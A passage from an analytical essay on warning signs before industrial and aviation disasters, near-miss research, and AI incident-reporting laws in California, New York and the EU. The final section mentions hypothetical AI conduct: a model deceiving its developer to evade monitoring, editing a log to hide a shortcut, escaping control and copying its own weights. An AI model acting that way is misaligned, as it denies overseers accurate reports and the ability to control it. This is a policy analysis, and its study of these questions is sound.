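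The training department then reasonably objected that operators who left the pumps running might fill the system completely and damage it. In August 1978 the department's manager asked another part of the company for advice, but the company still hadn't changed its instructions by the following March. The memos became exhibits at a public hearing in July 1979, and the NRC has kept the transcript.

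On 28 March 1979, the reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. The operators cut back the emergency pumps. This time the reactor was close to full power, and nobody blocked the valve for more than two hours. About half the core melted. The *Report Of The President's Commission* on the accident attributes the operators' confusion partly to deficient training. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers.

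Davis-Besse had reported its event to the NRC, where an official pointed out in January 1978 that operators might make this kind of mistake. The NRC didn't alert other plants either. People had largely understood the event, but nobody passed the warning on to the plants that needed it.

### Texas City

One unit at BP's Texas City refinery had a blowdown drum, a tank that collected liquid and vapour when the unit's relief valves opened. The vapour left through a stack open to the air, whereas a flare would have burned it off safely.

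The CSB found that this drum had released flammable material in four serious incidents between 1995 and the accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. Each release formed a vapour cloud at ground level, but none ignited. By its final report, the board knew of eight earlier releases, of which the refinery had investigated three, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. BP had also failed to investigate earlier faulty start-ups of the unit.

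The refinery had passed up at least two chances to replace this kind of equipment. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum at the plant as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum with an identical one, although Amoco's standards recommended connecting the drum to a flare when such work was done.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting the unit overfilled a tower. The liquid normally stood 6½ feet deep but reached 158 feet shortly before the accident, and the operators didn't know because an instrument was miscalibrated. Liquid poured into the drum and shot out of the stack like a geyser (CSB, 2025). The vapour ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the drum (CSB, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes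 Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*).

The refinery knew about the releases but mostly didn't analyse them. Each one showed that the drum could put a flammable cloud where people worked, and the refinery could have learned this without knowing that the next release would involve an overfilled tower. But analysis alone might not have been enough. The 1997 replacement suggests that managers didn't always pay for the safer design, even when the company's own standards included it. The CSB blamed years of cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP.

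### Macondo

The warning before the Macondo blowout was much more recent. On 23 December 2009, the drilling rig Sedco 711 was working on a well for Shell in the North Sea. Drillers fill a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back oil and gas. Another barrier deep in the well had passed a test, so the crew began replacing the mud with lighter seawater. The barrier then failed, and oil and gas entered the well and pushed mud up onto the rig before the crew closed the blowout preventer.

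Transocean, which owned the rig, prepared slides on the event, with the lesson that a barrier can fail even after passing a test. In April 2010 it sent an advisory to its North Sea rigs. The presidential commission that investigated Macondo concluded that neither the slides nor the advisory reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

On 20 April that crew was also replacing mud with seawater. They had misread a pressure test and believed the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. Oil and gas flowed into the well for about 50 minutes before they reacted, and the explosion that followed killed 11 people.

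Transocean argued that the North Sea event was irrelevant because it involved a different barrier and a different stage of work. The commission called these differences largely cosmetic. That seems mostly right, because the earlier event would have given the Deepwater Horizon crew a reason to keep watching the well after their test. It would not have taught them to read the test itself, since the Sedco 711 crew's test had given a good result, while theirs gave a bad one that they explained away. Transocean had analysed the event and written down the lesson, but sent it only to the rigs in one region.

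### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. They logged warnings about speed and altitude but did not mention the motor. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew as Lion Air flight 610 and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

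A fuller log entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground. After the crash, the FAA and Boeing knew about the fault. Within ten days the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, and Boeing began changing the software. In early December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two to three years. They assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

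The estimate of 15.4 crashes, which looked damning when a congressional committee published it in December 2019, covered an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. Only about 350 were flying in the winter after the Lion Air crash. If each aircraft stays in service for 30 years, the estimate works out at one crash for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, 350 aircraft flying for three months would have had about a 1% chance of another crash.

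An official who believed this figure could have thought it reasonable to wait a few months for the new software. A second crash so soon suggests the real risk was much higher, probably because pilots found the fault harder to handle than the analysts assumed. The FAA failed to act in time, but a poor analysis had also made waiting look safer than it was.

### Reagan airport

The FAA had thousands of records of aircraft coming close to each other at Reagan airport in Washington. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying south along the Potomac hit an American Airlines jet that was about to land on the airport's runway 33. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path that followed the river's east bank and passed beneath the approach to that runway. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the shoreline would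 have been about 75 feet below a landing jet, but the two aircraft collided at 278 feet.

A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told a Senate committee that a working group of controllers at the airport then proposed moving or closing that section of Route 4, and repeated the suggestion in later years. The controllers recalled getting no explanation of why senior managers didn't adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that word only for dangers on the ground.

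Meanwhile, several systems were recording close encounters:

| Record | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Cockpit collision warnings ordering a pilot to climb or descend, within 10 nautical miles of the airport | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month |
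| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

The monthly figure of 390 adds up to more than 15,000 encounters, of which 85 were extremely close, according to Flying. There were also 85 voluntary reports, but the match is a coincidence because the two counts cover different periods and use different measures.

The FAA had also built a system to detect dangerous encounters automatically. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it produced 874 reports of possible risks around the airport, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken the rules, and aircraft could come very close to each other without anyone doing so. When the weather allowed, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight. This practice, known as visual separation, has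 no minimum distance.

The other organisations each had less information. The airline reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the data on distances between aircraft. Army pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit, though one operator that did find out changed its procedures.

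Some people inside the FAA were afraid to speak. A safety specialist would talk to investigators only after she retired, and she described mandatory reports that nobody filed and harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. But controllers filed 520 voluntary reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023, so warnings still reached the agency despite this fear.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first among the causes. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway's approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes and data, and had failed to act on recommendations. The report also found that the helicopter crew had not kept clear of the jet, that the tower team was overloaded, and that the Army had not made sure pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be.

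### What has changed since the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the accident, and in March 2025 it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It also cut the hourly limit on landings from 36 to 26 and later raised it to 30, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). In May 2026 the FAA said controllers near congested airports had stopped using visual separation between helicopters and airplanes.

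NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Two deal directly with early signals. The board wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, and to tell the operators involved in time for them to investigate. In July 2026, NTSB chair Homendy said that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps (WTOP, *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations*, 2026).

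An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current that the agency had fully addressed seven of the recommendations. In September 2026, the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Ryan's *NTSB* (2026). One of those 11 concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In November, leading senators from both parties announced a deal to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft, but lawmakers had still not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to the Associated Press' *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). The next day, the National Academies published a review that Congress had commissioned. It found that some of the weaknesses in the safety system remained.

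### How often someone already had the warning

| First signal | Who had it | Accident | Time between | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve sticks open at Davis-Besse, September 1977 | The plant, Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | 18 months | Passing on |
| Vapour escapes from the blowdown drum, 1995 | The refinery | Texas City, March 2005 | About 10 years | Analysing, then acting |
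| Tested barrier fails under Sedco 711, December 2009 | Transocean | Macondo, April 2010 | 118 days | Passing on |
| Lion Air 610 crashes, October 2018 | Boeing and the FAA | Ethiopian 302, March 2019 | 132 days, or about three months from the FAA's estimate | Acting, after a poor analysis |
| Helicopter and jet nearly collide, 2013 | Airport controllers and the FAA | Reagan airport, January 2025 | More than 11 years | Analysing and acting |

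In all five cases, some organisation had a record of the warning sign before the accident. In three, the regulator had it too. Another report about a stuck valve or a low helicopter would probably have gone into the same files, so a rule that only increased the number of reports would have done little.

Texas City is the most likely exception. The refinery had mostly assessed the releases itself, so a duty to report each one to a regulator would have given someone outside the company a chance to ask about the drum. At Macondo, a report would have helped only if the recipient had then warned rigs in other countries.

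The time between a warning and an accident also affects whether a reporting deadline would help. Transocean had 118 days. Under a rule like Europe's current one for aviation, which allows about three months for a final analysis, it could have finished on time and still had a few weeks to warn its other rigs. At Texas City and Reagan, the warnings came years before the accidents, and a faster report would have made no difference.

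All five of these accidents had warnings on record, but accidents in general have them less often. Investigators can find a warning only if it left a trace. A mechanic who tightens a loose fitting and tells nobody leaves no trace, so a list of accidents with known warnings omits those where better reporting might have helped most.

### Incubation and normalised deviance

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into disasters and, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), described what he called an incubation period. Before a disaster, events build up that conflict with what people believe about the danger and how to avoid it. Nobody puts these events together, either because no one knows about all of them or because people interpret them to fit what they already believe. The incubation period ends when something happens that they can't explain away.

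Three Mile Island fits this pattern closely. The operators and their trainers believed that a high water level in the tank meant plenty of water in the reactor. The earlier event at Davis-Besse had shown that this could be false, but the person who answered Kelly's memo saw that it had ended well and concluded that the operators there had been right. Different people at Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC held the other pieces of information.

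Turner's account fits the 737 MAX less well. After Lion Air 610, the FAA knew what had caused the crash and had estimated the chance of another, so the danger was no longer hidden. The second crash is better explained by the agency's decision to accept a risk it had underestimated.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes another way people come to discount warnings. NASA's engineers had expected the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets to stay undamaged. When hot gas damaged some of them and the shuttle still came back safely, the engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable. Worse damage on later flights looked like a small departure from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. In 1986 a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.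 Vaughan stressed that the engineers were mostly following NASA's procedures, so looking for rule-breakers would not have revealed the problem.

At Reagan airport, helicopters and jets passed close to each other hundreds of times a month without colliding. Controllers came to rely on visual separation to get through busy periods, and Homendy describes a "make it work" mindset that had become routine. Supervisors could assign one controller to both helicopters and airplanes, and since 2023 they no longer had to record why. On the night of the accident, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were present to split them.

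The safety record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each of the 15,000 close encounters had the same small, independent chance of ending in a collision, the absence of a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about one in 5,000. At 390 encounters a month, that would still allow a collision about every 13 months on average. Experiments have also found that people can take a near miss as a sign that they are safe.

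But not everyone at Reagan had come to see the danger as normal. The working group kept asking for changes to the route for years. Vaughan's idea helps explain why the close passes didn't alarm the people who reviewed the data, but not why managers turned down controllers who were alarmed.

### The problem of hindsight

Warning signs are easier to find after an accident, because investigators know what to look for. After a helicopter hit a jet, the NTSB knew to search the databases for helicopters near jets. An analyst in 2024, before the collision, would have had to find the same pattern among reports of runway errors, wake turbulence, confusing charts and everything else that pilots report. NASA alone receives more than 100,000 such reports a year.

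Knowing the outcome also makes it seem more likely. In an experiment that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure historical conflict. Some were also told how it ended, but different groups were told different endings. They tended to rate the ending they were told as more likely than people who were told none did. An investigator who reads Dunn's memo after Three Mile Island also knows the outcome, and may wonder how anyone could have ignored the warning.

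Investigators rarely study warning signs that no accident followed. The cases here include some: nine relief valves had stuck open before Three Mile Island, eight known releases had come from the Texas City drum, and there had been more than 15,000 close encounters at Reagan, all without a comparable disaster. But these counts come only from places that eventually had an accident. Other refineries may have had the same kind of drum and the same record of releases, and never had a fire.

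Hindsight can't explain everything, though. Thirteen months before a core was uncovered, Dunn described how it could happen. Controllers at Reagan had identified the stretch of river where the aircraft later collided. They made these predictions without knowing the outcome, so the predictions are much better evidence than a pattern someone found in a database afterwards. But nobody knows how many other engineers and controllers wrote equally convincing warnings about accidents that never happened.

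### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would start with a group of airports, refineries or rigs, including the many that had no accident, rather than with a set of accidents. Researchers would define what counts as a signal before looking at what happened next, and the people judging the records would not know which sites later had an accident. Researchers could then compare the accident rates of sites with and without the signal.

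Judging whether a warning predicts accidents requires knowing how common it was at similar places without accidents. Suppose a study finds that all five places that had accidents had also had the warning. If 20% of all similar places had it, and it was unrelated to accidents, the chance of finding it at all five would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, so it would look like a very good predictor. But if 90% had it, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the five cases would be almost no evidence that it predicts accidents.

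The records needed for such a study exist for nuclear plants. An advisory committee to the NRC reviewed plants' event reports for 1976 to 1978, the years around Davis-Besse. It finished in September 1979, six months after Three Mile Island, so its members already knew which kind of event mattered. A blind test would need reviewers who could rank the reports without recognising the one about Davis-Besse, and they would be difficult to find now.

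Aviation offers a better chance, because computers measure distances between aircraft whether or not anyone is worried. Researchers could use data up to the end of 2024 to rank every large airport by how often helicopters and jets came close, and see where Reagan stood. If it came first out of 50 airports, the odds of that happening by luck would be one in 50. If it came twentieth, the count alone would have been a poor guide to where the collision would happen. After the accident the FAA analysed helicopter routes at other airports, but it left out Reagan. Airports are also hard to compare because the FAA has no standard definition of "too close", which is one reason the NTSB asked for one.

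Researchers would also have to record what people did about each signal. If the FAA had moved Route 4 in 2014, the collision would probably not have happened, and the controllers' proposal would now appear in a simple count as a false alarm.

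## What experiments and statistics show about learning from near misses

Before the collision at Reagan airport, managers could have taken thousands of harmless close encounters as a warning or as proof that the arrangement worked. Experiments suggest that people often find a record of near misses reassuring, even when they know the probability of an accident.

### The spacecraft and the rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the spacecraft was lost.

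Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who lost the spacecraft. The near miss had shown that the flaw was real, so anyone judging the decision rather than the result should have rated the lucky manager much like the one who failed.

The researchers then tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants in a simulation of driving a Mars rover learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and that driving through one had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Driving on meant about a 38% chance of losing the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged.

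About three-quarters of that half chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others, according to Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen's later account in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011). Both groups knew that the risk of wheel failure in a storm was 40%.

Surviving a danger can be a rational reason to feel safer. Suppose a driver thinks the risk of losing a rover in a storm is equally likely to be 40% or 5%. If the rover survives three storms, the driver should lower the average estimate from about 23% to 12%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this explained why people felt safer after near misses, but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. Giving managers an accurate probability may therefore not be enough to make them act on it.

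### Describing a near miss as almost a disaster

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied the question with more familiar dangers in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Participants decided what to do about a hurricane threatening their home, a cruise during hurricane season, or an oil rig in the path of a storm. Those who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened underestimated the danger and made riskier choices. Seeing it as a disaster that had almost happened counteracted this effect.

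If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can conclude that the city withstands hurricanes or that it was lucky. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the event a "resilient" near miss in the first case and a "vulnerable" one in the second.

Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) examined why the description of a near miss matters. It compared people who heard about a harmless near miss, a near miss with obvious signs of damage, or no near miss at all. The first group was the least likely to protect itself against the next hurricane. They were more optimistic than the others, but no fonder of risk.

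An alarming near miss may only remove the false reassurance. This comparison doesn't show that it makes people more careful than they would have been without a near miss. The alarming version also contained extra information about harm, so a safety manager shouldn't expect the same effect from just adding the word "almost" to a report.

AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. Most of the experiments used imaginary situations, and some evidence from real ones points the other way. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland, 106 of whom had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of those 106, depending on the hazard, rated the risk as higher,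 and close calls were significantly associated with seeing more risk.

The survey may fit the idea of a vulnerable near miss, because someone who has had a close call with a bull is unlikely to take it as proof of safety. Students who already worried about farm accidents may also have been quicker to notice and remember close calls. Either way, someone who was nearly hurt may react quite differently from a manager who reads about the incident a week later and sees that nobody was hurt.

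### What airlines learned from

The best evidence from an actual industry is Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), which used records of accidents and near misses at US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its statistical model compared each airline with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result.

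Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident, whether it was their own or another airline's. They also improved after near misses with obvious signs of danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, but not after those that looked harmless, such as an aircraft rolling on a runway when it should have been stopped. These examples come from Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016).

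The article describes the second kind as near misses that have yet to cause an accident, but its example is a type of event that has caused one. In 1977 a jet at Tenerife began its take-off without clearance and hit another aircraft, killing 583 people. The two kinds may differ more in how alarming an event looks at the time than in whether that type of event has ever killed anyone.

The study can't prove that the near misses caused the improvement. An airline that has had an unlucky run of accidents will usually have fewer afterwards even if it changes nothing, so some of the apparent learning from its own accidents may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement after other airlines' accidents. The result for harmless-looking near misses could mean that airlines ignored valuable warnings, or that many of those events carried little risk and there was little to learn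 from them.

A study of NASA suggests that managers can influence whether people recognise a near miss. According to Design World, it used records of anomalies on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA was better at recognising near misses, instead of counting them as successes, when its leaders emphasised both safety and the importance of the project. The finding is useful because emphasising importance could easily have had the opposite effect, by making people reluctant to delay a launch. But it covers only whether NASA recognised near misses, not whether it fixed the problems behind them.

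### Do reporting systems reduce accidents?

These studies are about how people respond to near misses they know about. A reporting system is meant to tell more people about near misses, but the evidence that doing so reduces harm is weak.

Hospitals are the best place to study whether reporting reduces harm, because they run reporting systems and injure far more people than airlines do. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals, which found preventable harm in 7% of stays. A 2015 review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, found some evidence that reporting led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

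One likely reason is that hospitals often do little with the reports. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a later study of the people who use these systems, cites earlier research in which only 3% of processed reports included a written recommendation for preventing a repeat. Some incidents don't need one, and staff may fix others without writing anything down. But 30 recommendations from 1,000 reports are unlikely to make patients noticeably safer.

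The hospital evidence is therefore more about collecting reports than acting on them. It shows that a government can't assume mandatory reporting alone will reduce accidents, but it doesn't show that a system with good analysis and follow-up would fail.

In aviation, chemical plants and offshore drilling, the case for reporting still rests mainly on examples of particular fixes. For instance, the FAA agreed to correct mismatched charts after an alert from NASA. These examples show that reports can remove hazards, but it is much harder to estimate how many accidents reporting has prevented.

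Reporting systems are hard to evaluate partly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has five a year, and a new reporting system reduces the average to four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 70 years of data from before the change and 70 from after it. Crash counts might therefore never be enough to show that an aviation reporting system works, even if it works very well. By contrast, if a group of hospitals cut serious injuries from 1,000 a year to 800, two years of data would probably be enough.

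Other safety measures are also introduced alongside reporting systems. NASA's system began at about the same time as the new rules on approach clearances and an FAA requirement that airliners carry a device to warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. If fewer airliners then flew into mountains, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

A regulator could get better evidence by introducing a new reporting system at different sites in a random order and comparing sites that had it with sites still waiting for it. Other changes over the same period would affect both groups. The regulator would need to measure the results from patients' records or automatic monitoring rather than from reports, because the new system would itself change how many events people reported.

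### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers have relied on a simpler argument for counting near misses. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were fixed, a company could reduce serious accidents just by reducing near misses.

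Part of this idea is reasonable. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, hospital reporting rests partly on the premise that many near misses usually come before a serious event and have the same causes. But even when the causes are the same, as at Dulles, the ratio of near misses to serious events may differ from one danger to another.

The ratio even depends on the definition of a near miss. At Reagan airport it was about 15,000 to 1 counting all close encounters, or 85 to 1 counting only the extremely close ones. Neither figure is a good guide to other airports or other dangers.

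A fixed ratio can also lead a company to focus on the wrong events. Suppose workers at a chemical plant trip 990 times a year, and the plant has 10 gas leaks a year. Each trip has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and each leak has a one in 100 chance.

| | Near misses a year | Expected fatal accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 0.110 |
| If the plant halves the trips | 505 | 0.105 |
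| If the plant halves the gas leaks | 995 | 0.060 |

Putting up handrails that halve the trips would cut the plant's near misses by almost half, but its fatal accidents by less than 5%. Halving the leaks instead would cut fatal accidents by about 45% but hardly change the total number of near misses, so a manager who watched only that total would choose the handrails.

A weaker version of Heinrich's claim has better support. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 US mining establishments and found that a mine's less serious injuries helped predict its later deaths. That makes sense if poorly run mines have more accidents of every kind. But the study covered injuries, which mines have to record, so its finding may not apply to near misses, which workers can choose not to mention.

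### Why a count of reports is a poor measure of safety

Suppose a company has 1,000 near misses a year and its staff report 10% of them. It then improves its equipment and its reporting, so near misses fall to 800 and staff report 25%. Reports double from 100 to 200 even though the company has become safer. If staff stop trusting management and report only 5% of the 800, reports fall to 40, and the company could present the drop as progress.

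Reporting rules also determine which events are counted. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) draws on event reports from nuclear plants and notes that they cover only events serious enough to pass the reporting threshold. If an operator misreads a display and quickly recovers, the error may go unreported. The paper therefore treats the reports as evidence of how things go wrong, rather than how often.

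But having no accidents is also a poor measure, since a company can be lucky. *The fair reward problem* (2019) argues that organisations should consider how close their near misses came to being accidents, and that not penalising severe ones encourages overconfidence. Dillon and Tinsley similarly suggest that organisations miss a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near misses.

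This advice could easily backfire. If a manager loses a bonus whenever staff report a near miss, the staff will learn not to report any. A company can reduce this problem by judging managers on how they responded to warnings. It could also judge them on events recorded by monitoring equipment, which managers can't hide by discouraging reports.

### What this supports in a reporting system

The experiments are a reason for a regulator to ask for more than the outcome in a report. Someone who reads only that "the operator stopped the pump and no fuel escaped" may feel safe. The reporting form could also include questions about which protections failed, which one prevented the accident, and what would have happened if that one had failed too.

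The answers should be accurate. If companies describe every stuck valve as a near-catastrophe, analysts will learn to ignore the term, and the serious cases will be as hard to find as before. The experiments tested how individuals react to a few near misses, so they can't show how an analyst would react to an alarming report after reading many others that month.

Telling reporters what happened to their reports is a plausible idea, but it is less well tested. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a hospital programme built around such feedback, and its early trials are meant to refine the programme. Feedback may encourage people to keep reporting, but it won't protect patients unless the hospital also acts on the reports.

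Follow-up most deserves a regulator's money, because so few hospital reports led to a recommendation. Someone should be responsible for each fix, and someone else should check whether it worked. A plant can count how often a valve sticks before and after a repair, and learn in months rather than decades whether the repair worked. If the valve still sticks as often, the repair has failed, even if everyone reported the problem on time.

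## What AI developers must report now

If an AI developer loses control of a model, American law usually requires it to tell the authorities only if somebody is hurt. California's reporting law has one narrow exception to this rule. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but no federal statute requires them to. The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm.

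### California

California's law covers frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
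- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model evading human control, helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

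If thieves copy a model's weights but haven't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as an incident involving weights, but an offshore operator has to report a blowout preventer that fails a test even if no oil has escaped.

Only the deception clause covers an early signal. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is reasonable because developers would otherwise have to report many of their own tests. If a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking skills, that can still count.

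But the deception must also show that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion has become materially more likely. If a model edits a log file to hide that it took a shortcut, it has deceived its developer, but an engineer could honestly decide that the deception hasn't made such a disaster more likely. Airlines also have to judge whether some faults could endanger an aircraft, but they have lists of other faults that they must report whether or not they think them dangerous.

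The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The law doesn't make clear whether discovering an incident means noticing the event or realising that it qualifies, and in a case of deception the two could be months apart.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, not near misses in general. For example, it may not apply if a model escapes and starts tampering with hospital equipment but hasn't yet deceived its developer or hurt anyone.

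The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to explain which safeguards failed or what stopped the event from getting worse. A developer that learns more later may amend the report, but doesn't have to.

Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under this law. Even a company just above the revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million a day. If reporting an incident would cost a company more than $1 million in lost business, the fine alone wouldn't make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to find out.

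Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set a different schedule. A summary could describe a weakness before it has led to an incident, but the developer decides what to include. Employees who work on these risks can warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The law protects them from retaliation whether or not anyone has been hurt, but it doesn't require them to report.

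The Legislature said it wanted reports to help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, but a dangerous capability discovered in testing is not an incident that developers must report. Starting by January 2027, the state must review each year how the law defines the models and companies it covers, but the required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

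### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally chose a trigger better suited to early signals. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required developers to report several kinds of event, even if no one was injured, when the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls.

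Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. She announced that developers would have 72 hours to report, and that fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Similar laws in both states make compliance easier, but California's reporting trigger is narrower than the one New York's legislature had passed. Hochul's announcement also counted the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes a month to decide could still report on time.

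In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that computing power is a poor way to decide whom such a law should cover. A small model that can browse the web and control a computer may be riskier than a larger one that only answers questions. They also point out that when a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. They therefore want reports from the companies that deploy models as well as those that train them. The same criticisms apply to California's law.

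Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315, so developers may have to compare several states' definitions to determine whether they must report an event.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these companies to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

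A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This covers more kinds of harm than California's law, and property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion. But a near miss doesn't count, because the incident must lead to harm.

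The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, and a final one is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

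The code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as a cybersecurity breach. This applies even if no one is hurt, so it is the closest the European texts come to covering an early warning sign. The code doesn't make clear whether a failed attempt counts.

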